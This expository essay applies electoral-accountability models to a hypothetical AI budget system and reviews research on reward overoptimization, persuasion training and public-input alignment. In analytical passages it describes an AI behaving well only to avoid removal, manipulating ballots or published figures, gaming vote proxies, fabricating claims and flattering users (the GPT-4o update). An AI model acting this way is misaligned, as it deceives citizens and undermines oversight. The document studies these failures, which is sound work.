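Ferejohn concluded that voters should never move the bar. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in the proof. A high bar in later terms makes the office less worth keeping, so the politician has less reason to work now. In a case like the one above, if a politician who loses can never return, voters do best by lowering the bar over time. The politician's chance of re-election then rises from 50% in the first term towards 68%. In a related model by Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, first-term politicians are among the hardest-working, and effort tends to fall the longer they serve.

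### One bit and 48 budgets

The threat of losing a vote can constrain a system much sooner than the system can learn from votes. In the hard case described earlier, each monthly choice changed the chance of a yes vote by 0.9 percentage points, and the budget system needed about 6,700 terms to learn most of the right choices.

Suppose the system knows which budget citizens prefer but would gain something from choosing the other. If staying in office is worth 3.5 to it after discounting, one month's bad choice reduces that value by 0.9%, or about 0.03. If the system would gain less than this each month from the bad choice, it will choose the budget citizens prefer in all 48 months of its first term. The prospect of a vote therefore affects 48 decisions before the vote takes place, although the result carries at most one bit.

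The same example shows how weak the threat can be, since any monthly gain above 0.03 would outweigh it. In general, the strength of the threat is the value of staying in office multiplied by how much cheating lowers the chance of winning. A politician who keeps office 80% of the time if he behaves well and 30% of the time if he cheats risks losing half of the 3.5, or 1.75, so he would cheat for a gain of 3. Recessions and party loyalty therefore weaken the incentive to behave well, as well as making votes hard to interpret, whenever they make the result depend less on what the government does.

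Voters also have to agree on what they are judging. Suppose three equally populated regions each demand 10 million in local spending. The government needs the support of only two, so the third gets nothing. That region would do better to ask for 9 million, but then another would have to ask for less, and so on. Ferejohn proves that in equilibrium all voters demand nothing and get nothing. If they judge the government by total output instead of their own share, they regain as much control as a single voter would have. He acknowledges that they may disagree about which overall standard to use.

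### Selecting and punishing

All politicians in Ferejohn's model have the same abilities and aims, so voters lose nothing by replacing one. Fearon considers what happens when politicians differ and voters want to pick the good ones. A politician's record then matters as evidence of what she would do next.

Voting to punish an incumbent can conflict with voting for the better candidate. Suppose an incumbent has cheated in a way that any politician would, but she is more capable than her challenger. To punish her, voters must remove her, but they would be better off over the next term if they kept her. If she expects them to keep her, the threat of removal won't deter her from cheating.

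The threat of punishment can also hide the differences between politicians that voters need to see. Suppose half of all politicians are honest, the other half cheat whenever they benefit from it, and nobody may serve more than two terms. Cheating brings a gain of 3, and office is worth 5. If the discount factor δ is 0.7, everyone behaves well in the first term, voters re-elect them all, and half of them cheat in the second term because they can't be re-elected again. If δ is 0.5, the dishonest ones cheat in the first term and voters remove them, so nobody who reaches a second term cheats. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that term limits can help voters for this reason. The limits make office less valuable, which encourages politicians to act on their own views and lets voters see which politicians disagree with them.

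Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) show in *Accountability and Information in Elections* that whether punishing politicians conflicts with selecting able ones depends on how effort and ability combine. A stronger incentive to work makes results less informative about ability if hard work can make up for low ability. If hard work instead achieves more when the politician is able, the incentive makes results more informative, and punishing and selecting support each other.

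### Governors who cannot run again

Barro's rule does not constrain a politician in a final term. Many US states limit how long a governor may serve, so researchers can test the rule by comparing governors who can run again with those who cannot. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, made this comparison for 1950 to 1986. They found that taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again. They found this effect when the governor was a Democrat, and they report that the resulting fiscal cycle lowered state income.

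When Besley and Case extended the data to the mid-1990s, in work circulated as *Political Institutions and Policy Choices* (2002), they found that the effect had gradually disappeared. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose offer an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). Early in the period, most governors who could not run again were in their only permitted term. Many states later allowed a second term, so more of those who could not run again had already won re-election, and voters had had a chance to remove the worst.

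Alt and colleagues studied 14 states that switched from one-term to two-term limits, using data from 1950 to 2000. The table compares two groups of governors with first-term governors who could not run again:

| | First term, can run again | Second term, cannot run again |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| Taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher |

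The first column measures the effect of facing another election, and the second the effect of having survived one. The two effects are about the same size, although the 0.45 points of growth was not statistically significant. A study comparing the two groups would conclude that term limits hardly matter, which is roughly what happened as two-term limits spread.

The comparisons controlled for differences between states, national changes in each year and each state's own trend. The results also held when Alt and colleagues left out the governors in office when the rules changed, whose popularity might have prompted the change. But lower spending is a sign of good government only if voters want it, so the growth figures and a similar drop in state borrowing costs are better evidence that governors worked harder. The second column reflects experience as well as selection, since second-term governors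 have had longer to learn the job.

### An issue that few people vote on

List and Sturm (2004) argue in *How Elections Matter* that a single vote on a whole record can influence even minor policies, because a few people care about one issue so much that it decides their vote. A governor who can run again has a reason to please whichever side of the issue has more of these voters, even if everyone else is indifferent.

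They tested this with data on environmental spending in 48 states from 1960 to 2000, covering fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources. They classified the eight states with the most members of environmental organizations per person as green. If governors had been courting single-issue voters, those who could no longer run should have spent less in green states and more elsewhere. Governors who could no longer run spent about 5.5% less in green states and 3.5% more in the others. Among those who had barely won their last election, the estimates were 15% less and 7.5% more. Governors who had won about 65% of the two-candidate vote spent the same whether or not they could run again.

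The opposite signs are convincing because a general tendency to spend more in a final term could not produce both. The result for green states is less certain, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance as List and Sturm count more states as green.

These governors could not have learned what environmentalists wanted from election totals. They must have learned it elsewhere, and the next election gave them a reason to act on it. The threat of losing votes moved policy towards the people whose votes depended on the issue, who may be a small minority. If the budget system faced the same incentive, it would serve whichever citizens were most likely to change their vote, even when other people had more at stake.

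### What escapes the threat

Politicians have little to fear from actions that voters never discover. If voters notice the cheating 80% of the time and otherwise keep the politician, his expected loss is 80% of 3.5, or 2.8, so a gain of 3 is worth the risk. The chance of discovery would have to be at least 86% to deter him. If the budget system quietly gave contracts to firms that supported it, citizens might never see the connection.

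Some work is public but hard to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks, rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest, and a weaker incentive can be better for everyone. Suppose the budget system divides ten units of effort between repairing roads, which citizens notice, and checking groundwater, which they don't. The benefit of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives a total benefit of 4.5. If votes depend only on roads and the system puts all its effort there, the total falls to 3.2. Even if the threat of losing a vote made the system work 50% harder, the total would be only 3.9.

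List and Sturm's findings suggest that a task can avoid this fate if some group of voters watches it closely. But *Elections* (2014), a chapter in a handbook on public accountability, concludes that elections hold governments to account well only on matters that voters focus on, and only where races are competitive and responsibilities are clear.

Harm that arrives after the vote is harder still to deter. If the damage from a decision appears one term late, removal also comes one term later. At a discount factor of 0.7, an office worth 5 then counts for 2.45 instead of 3.5, so a gain of 3 becomes enough for the politician to cheat. If the damage appears after he has left office for good, voters cannot punish him. Barro considers making a politician's pension depend on how he behaves in his final term, and suggests that parties may do something similar by offering later appointments to those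 who behaved well. Ferejohn notes that parties outlast their politicians and so have a reason to restrain them.

### Whether an AI system would respond

The argument applies to an AI system only if the system has an accurate model of what citizens want, expects replacement to matter, cannot shape the vote, and has a rival that could take over.

The first condition is in serious doubt. By Fearon's definition, an agent is accountable to people only if they have the power to reward or punish it. Removing a system does not punish it if it places no value on its position. If training taught the budget system to care only about each month's results, it would give no weight to a vote three years away. The threat might still work through the company that runs the system. The company would lose a valuable contract if the system were voted out, so it would have a reason to retrain the system, provided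 it could detect and correct the problem.

Citizens could also vote out a bad system that did not try to avoid removal. This would be selection, and it would require voters to recognize a bad system from its record, so the limits on what one vote can reveal would apply again. If the system did try to avoid removal, it might behave well only to keep its position. Its record would then match that of a system that shared citizens' aims, until it no longer expected a vote to threaten it.

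The second condition is also doubtful. Barro assumes that incumbents have no control over how elections are run, but a system that drafts the ballot question and publishes the economic figures has plenty of influence. Making the system value its position more would strengthen the threat but would also give it more reason to manipulate the vote.

A country has more control over whether a replacement exists. In Ferejohn's model, challengers matter only because they are available, and voters lose control if a defeated incumbent is likely to return. Suppose the budget system expects to be back after one term, so that it would lose 3 instead of 5 if voted out. At a discount factor of 0.7, the discounted loss is 2.1, which is too small to deter the system from cheating for a gain of 3. If the rival came from the same company, the company might lose similarly little from a defeat. Citizens also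 have to be willing to switch. If replacing the system would disrupt tax collection for a year, they might keep it after a poor term, and a system that expected this would have less reason to perform well. The country could reduce that risk by paying an independent operator to keep a second system ready to take over.

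## What happens when a system optimizes for votes

A system optimized to stay in office can win votes without giving citizens what they want. A system that learns from votes uses each result as evidence about preferences and chooses the budget citizens would most want, while one that maximizes votes chooses the budget that will get the largest vote share. The two budgets are guaranteed to match only if preferences alone affect how people vote.

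A system meant to learn citizens' preferences can end up maximizing votes without anyone intending it. Suppose the budget system's developers want a model of those preferences, and past vote shares are the only data they can test it against. They keep whichever model predicts those shares best. If tax rebates just before polling day have won votes in the past, the model will score rebates highly, whether citizens value them or just remember them. The scores are forecasts of votes, even though the developers may call them "preferences", so a system that maximizes them will send out rebates and would also move money from disaster preparedness to relief.

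Votes can dominate even when they are only a small part of the score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a large reward for a final goal and a small one for a stage on the way to it. The best policy under such a proxy can be to stay at that stage. Suppose the budget system scores 1 point for every popular month and 10 points for a pension reform that takes a month and makes the system unpopular for the next 20. Repeatedly reforming and recovering earns about 0.5 points a month, while staying popular earns 1, so the system never carries out the reform.

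### Attributes that votes leave out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a machine optimizes a proxy that covers only some of the things people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as health and safety. People want more of each, but all the attributes draw on shared resources. The machine raises the proxy as far as those resources allow.

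Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a better score.

That isn't always harmful, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition for harm: for any level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level. Optimization then eventually takes people below any given level of utility, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This applies to every fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute, whatever optimization method the machine uses.

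Suppose the budget system divides 10 billion between hospitals and water mains. Patients notice shorter waiting times before polling day, but nobody sees the pipes corroding, so votes depend only on hospitals. Each doubling of spending on either service adds one unit of utility.

| Hospitals (billion) | Water mains (billion) | Score based on votes | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
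| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.3 | −3.3 |

Optimizing for votes helps at first because hospitals start out short of money. After the even split, every transfer to them does more harm than good, although the score keeps rising. The last step raises the score by only 0.01 and lowers total utility by 3.3.

The theorem's condition on how far an attribute can fall matters in practice, because a law requiring at least 2 billion for water mains would prevent any loss compared with the starting point. The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays the same, but water mains would start to affect votes if pipes began to burst before polling day. The greatest danger therefore comes from damage that stays hidden for longer than a term.

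### Language models trained on simulated voters

A system can also win votes by changing what people hear about a policy without changing the policy itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the biographies of US congressional candidates. For each of 1,024 candidates, a model wrote two campaign statements. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then played twenty voters, each with a different personal profile, who read both statements and chose one.

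El and Zou then trained the model to produce the statements that most voters had chosen, along with the reasoning it had written before each one. A second method also trained it to predict each voter's thoughts about the two statements. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new candidates, while GPT-4o checked the statements for disinformation and populist rhetoric:

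| Model and training | Share of simulated votes | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Statements with populist rhetoric, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements | 52.4% | 5.7%, 7.0% | 26.7%, 30.0% |
| Qwen, also voters' thoughts | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 23.0%, 24.5% |
| Llama, also voters' thoughts | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 23.0%, 25.0% |

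The paper's summary combines figures from two models when it says that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Llama's 4.9-point gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. The increases of 22.3% and 12.5% came from Qwen, with a gain of 2.4 points.

The percentages are also relative increases. Qwen's 22.3% is a rise from 5.7% to 7.0% of statements, or about 13 more in 1,024. If the statements were independent samples, that difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

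The finding on populism is much firmer than the one on disinformation, because it held up when El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models again gained votes, and populist rhetoric rose in all four cases, by 19.3% on average. Disinformation fell in one case and rose slightly in the others, for an average change of zero.

Before training, one statement described the candidate as a defender of the Constitution. After training, it included the phrase "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou consider such rhetoric harmful because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, though some voters may want a candidate who attacks the other side. Either way, the biographies were the same before and after training, so the extra votes can't be due to any change in what the candidates offered.

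### How far simulated voters resemble real ones

El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Real voters also hear opponents' replies and may recognize a false claim. Nobody appears to have repeated the election experiment with real voters.

Simulated audiences may also have different tastes from real ones. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared real answers on an online platform with answers that language models wrote to attract different levels of engagement. To attract more, the models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real engagement was associated with emotional and expressive writing, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. If voters respond as the platform's users did, El and Zou's simulation may have understated the reward for inflammatory statements.

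The best evidence from real people concerns political opinions rather than votes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with language models about political issues. In one method, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn, which increased the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points. Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

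More than a third of the immediate effect remained in a follow-up a month later. A system that persuades citizens before a vote could therefore change the opinions it is supposed to learn from, then treat the result as support for its policies.

A later experiment, also with a simulated audience, found a much larger increase in false claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Another model played the juror, and the reward depended on how far the juror moved towards conviction. When the juror began at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so Wei and colleagues could identify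 fabrications more reliably than El and Zou could in campaign statements.

Some of the fabrications seem to have been mistakes, because the models became worse during training at recognizing when their own claims lacked evidence. But the reward still favoured using false claims, and when Wei and colleagues trained the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly, the models used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

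### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

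This is OpenAI's early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is still useful evidence because the company had access to the training process and was explaining its own mistake.

A thumbs-up is like a small approval rating for a single answer. It arrives within moments, but it doesn't show whether the user valued accuracy, kindness or agreement. Users, like the assistant's reviewers, rate an answer before they have acted on it. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

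Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. It later called that decision wrong.

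Frequent feedback did not prevent the failure, but close monitoring kept it short. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of completing the release and took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version. If the budget system developed a similar fault just after a vote, citizens would have to wait almost four years to vote again.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

Reward models fitted to millions of careful comparisons can fail in a similar way. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this with a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against them. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the smaller models' scores could keep rising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the two scores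 as the measure of overoptimization.

Random error alone can make the highest-scoring drafts seem better than they are. Suppose the drafts' true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts will score about 4.6 above average, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 above average. Quality still rises as the number of drafts grows, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls when the highest-scoring drafts have flaws that the model rewards, such as confident false claims.

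More comparisons raise the limit on useful optimization, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may drift from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To make full use of ten times as many comparisons, developers should increase K by only about 2.3, because a larger increase risks overoptimization.

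Comparisons help a system select from a set of options, and the best option improves slowly as the set grows. Ten error-free comparisons are enough to rank five budgets by comparing every pair. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of the five is on average 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical budget. The assistant's 7.3 million comparisons, 730,000 times as many, could rank about 3,800 drafts in the same way, and the best would be on average 3.6 standard deviations better than a typical draft, about three times the improvement.

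The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but for the smallest reward models, growth proportional to log M fitted about equally well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was again used in place of human judges, so the experiments don't test errors that human judges share.

Predicting past votes well doesn't make a model a good training target either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, labelled by which story received more votes. It correctly predicted the preferred story in 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it and used those judges to train story-writing models.

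Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with judges that answered directly reached higher peak ratings from the gold model. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, on a scale like chess ratings where writers that win more comparisons rate higher. Training had led the writers to produce new kinds of story, and a judge's accuracy on old stories was a poor guide to its accuracy on these. A model that predicts votes on past budgets could likewise fail when the system starts proposing unfamiliar ones.

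Dense feedback tends to fail later than infrequent votes when the problem is random error or too few examples, because more comparisons reduce both. It can fail just as early when most reviewers share a mistake or the questions omit something important. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimization persists in RLHF, in direct training on preference pairs and in methods that only select among finished answers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that more capable agents often make the problem worse, getting a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones.

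### Limiting how far the system moves

One remedy is to keep the system close to a policy that people already trust. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason for this by calculating how many bits about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, an acceptable result averages at least 0.5, and an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.01. If the agent could bring about any particular outcome in at most one situation in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

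A national count of 20 million votes carries at most about 24 bits. The assistant's 7.3 million comparisons carry at most 7.3 million bits, or about 2.7 million if reviewers make mistakes as often as InstructGPT's labellers seemed to. But the calculated requirement of 2.3 million assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays large even if people's preferences are the same across groups of similar outcomes. Real preferences may generalize much further than that, so the 2.3 million figure is a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate.

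But they also prove that, however few bits are available, some proxy within that limit can improve on an uninformed policy if the optimization is weak enough and some of the agent's possible starting policies are better than others. A few votes could therefore justify modest changes to the budget, but not an unrestricted search for the budget that would win the most votes.

The form of the limit on drift affects how safe the system is. If the budget system chose the best of 20 proposals from trusted officials, its drift K would be about 2, and an action that the officials would propose one time in a million could become at most 20 times as likely. A system limited only to the same K could raise that action's probability to about 18% while leaving everything else almost unchanged. Choosing among trusted proposals is therefore much safer, but the system can't find a good policy that none of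 the officials would suggest. Gölz and colleagues showed that the drift penalty in standard RLHF can also make results worse.

### Votes as a check and measures of what they omit

The country could also keep votes out of training and use them to check the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing a trained model on human judgements that its developers held back, because a high reward-model score is not enough. An election would be a more independent test if the budget system learned from surveys and consultations but never from forecasts of votes.

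Real elections are too rare for a system to overoptimize for votes by trial and error, but it can consult a model of voters as often as it likes. El and Zou, for example, collected about 20,000 choices in one round using 1,024 candidates and 20 simulated voters. A rule against training on votes would therefore also have to cover simulated voters and approval polls. The rule would be hard to enforce on a system that tried to avoid removal, because it would have its own reason to predict the result.

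Voters can't judge what they don't see, so somebody has to measure it. An independent body could inspect the water mains and publish their condition before polling day. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine holds constant every attribute that a suitable proxy omits, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Listing these attributes is difficult because people may not realize they value something until it deteriorates.

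Another of their remedies is to update the proxy often, so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and makes only small changes between updates. Suppose the budget system moves 0.5 billion a month from water mains to hospitals. It reaches the best split after 6 months, is back at the original level of utility after 12, and has nothing left for water mains after 16. If it moved 0.05 billion a month, citizens would still be benefiting when they voted after 48 months. But a vote to keep or replace the system works only as an off switch, so citizens would need another way to add water mains to its objectives.

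Developers can also penalize known kinds of cheating directly. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic, the models used less than half as many. They also gained much less in persuasion, about 27%, whereas training on persuasion alone had raised the juror's shift by about 75% for the smaller model. The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. They also relied on another AI model to detect the tactics, so a system could learn to use them in ways that model misses instead of dropping them.

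## How prior knowledge makes a few votes go further

In the earlier calculations, learning 48 monthly choices from votes took thousands of years because the budget system began with no information about what citizens wanted. A real system would start with surveys, past consultations and a great deal of text people have written. In Bayesian statistics, this starting knowledge is the prior, which gives each possible set of preferences a probability before the vote. The votes then need to supply only enough information to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

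Suppose researchers have used surveys to write 16 value profiles, each describing what budget the public would want in any circumstances. If all 16 are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If one profile already has a probability of one half and the others share the rest equally, the uncertainty falls to 2.95 bits.

A system that described preferences with a thousand free weights, and had to place each within a sixteenth of its range, would need 4 bits per weight, or 4,000 in total. A national vote carries half a bit when signal and noise are equally strong, so 4 bits would take at least eight votes, or 32 years, and 4,000 bits would take 32,000 years. The profiles may be just as detailed as the weights, but the votes don't have to supply that detail because the surveys already have.

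### Updating on a referendum

Bayes' rule states how a result should change the odds between two profiles:

odds after the vote = odds before × (chance of the result under A / chance under B)

Suppose support for a higher fuel duty would average 55% if profile A is right and 45% if profile B is right. Campaigns, recessions and other disturbances shift the result with a standard deviation of 5 points. A referendum result of 53% is then 0.4 standard deviations from the average under A and 1.6 from the average under B. If the disturbances are normally distributed, that result is e^((1.6² − 0.4²)/2) ≈ 3.3 times as likely under A as under B.

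If the two profiles were equally likely before the vote, A now has a probability of 77%. If A started at 20%, it rises only to 45%, so two systems with different priors can update on the same referendum and still rank the profiles differently. The system that started at 20% is also less certain than it was before the vote, because the result favored the profile it had rated less likely.

### Shared components and individual weights

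Dense feedback can supply the prior. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) describes a method that starts with comparisons from many people and records who made each one. From these it learns a small set of shared scoring functions and a few weights for each person. A person's reward model is the sum of the shared functions, weighted by that person's weights. One function might score brevity and another warmth, though learned functions need not have such simple meanings.

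For a new person, the method keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, using logistic regression with a penalty for large weights. At the strength Freedman uses, the penalty is equivalent to a prior that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Twenty comparisons provide at most 20 bits, which is about 3.3 bits for each of six weights but would be almost nothing per parameter in a full reward model with billions of them.

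Freedman tried this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The shared functions were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each simulated person had hidden weights on the six, with more weight on authority and purity in the earlier periods. Each made 20 comparisons on questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy. The fitted models then ranked pairs of answers to new questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Their rankings matched those implied by the hidden weights on 91% of pairs for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Guessing would match 50%.

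These simulated people cared about exactly the six things the method allowed for. The experiment therefore shows that 20 comparisons can be enough when the prior is right, but it doesn't show that six concerns are enough to describe real people. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new user's weights.

The fitted models can also serve as a jury that votes on what an AI system should do, and new members can replace old ones as values change. If the population's values move by at most δ a year and jurors serve for ω years, out-of-date jurors add an error of at most (ω − 1)δ/2. For a five-year term, that is at most 2δ. A shorter term reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population. The bound covers only changes in how people weigh the shared functions, so a concern that none of the functions captures could spread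 through the whole population without changing the bound.

The same idea reduces the number of votes a country needs. If surveys showed that citizens' views on ten budget issues could be described by two shared components, the number of differently worded votes needed for a typical error of 0.25 would fall from the 220 estimated earlier to 23. At one vote every four years, 23 votes would still take 92 years, so in practice most of the reduction in time would have to come from an even stronger prior or more questions per ballot.

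### Public input on how models behave

A language model can apply a short instruction in millions of conversations because it has already learned from text what people mean by words like "respectful". Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses this knowledge. Developers write a list of principles, and the model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one in each pair that fits the principles better. These choices replace some of the human comparisons in training.

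In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let the public write the list. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They then divided the participants into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723.

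*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support softens the majority rule, since a statement needs at least about 72% support in each group to pass. But a principle could still pass if almost 15% of each group rejected it, or almost 28% of one group if the other agreed unanimously, and it would then govern the model's answers to those people too.

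About half the ideas in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list, otherwise identically. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the whole spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

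This is good evidence that the list mattered, but it does not isolate the effect of the votes, because the two lists also differed in style and repetition. The votes determined only which of the 275 statements to keep, which is at most 275 bits of information. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, the rules for removing other statements, and a cutoff that gave the public list 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

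Much of the resulting behaviour probably came from what the model already knew. *C3AI* (2025) cites work by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public list to train a model it released. The paper distinguishes public input that informs a company from decisions that bind it, and this exercise only informed Anthropic.

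OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with rules the company had already written. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

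A researcher and a reasoning model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company revised its guidelines on political content, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports, but set aside proposals on tailored political content and on erotica for adults. It did not check the final wording with participants. Models also do not fully follow the Model Spec. In later tests, OpenAI found that compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

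Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a newer, much larger exercise that asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, without asking them to vote. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Answers in people's own words can reveal wishes that nobody had thought to put in a profile, but somebody still has to decide how to act on them.

### Delegates that predict votes

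An AI delegate applies the same approach to one person, predicting how she would vote on questions she has not answered. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential campaign. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half the participants and tested them on the other half. For each person in the test, the models received details such as age, education and political orientation, but none of that person's choices.

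The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a tougher baseline, which assumed that people on the left always pick Lula's policies and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where party loyalty can't be used to predict the choice. Some of that accuracy may come from policies that nearly everyone likes, which a model can learn without any information about the individual.

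Supplementing a random sample of participants with a model's predictions for the rest also gave a more accurate estimate of what all 267 wanted than the sample alone. But the models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, even when Gudiño-Rosero trained them on equal numbers from each group. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 Stanford class that tested AI delegates that had talked to the people they represented. Thirty students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why they were being asked. A week later, each student taught an AI agent about their views, and the agent voted on the same proposals. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time.

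The article compares this with 50% for coin flips, a weak baseline. If the class split 62–38 on a typical proposal, an agent that always voted with the majority would have done as well without learning anything about its student. Two agents got all ten votes right. If every agent had the same 62% chance on each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur in only about 3% of such classes, so those two may really have been better than the others.

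After about twenty questions, one of the two students noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered. She told it to ask ten questions that it expected her to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student asked his agent to argue with him about his values. Both methods are promising, but the evidence that they caused the students' success is weak, because they were picked out after the students had won.

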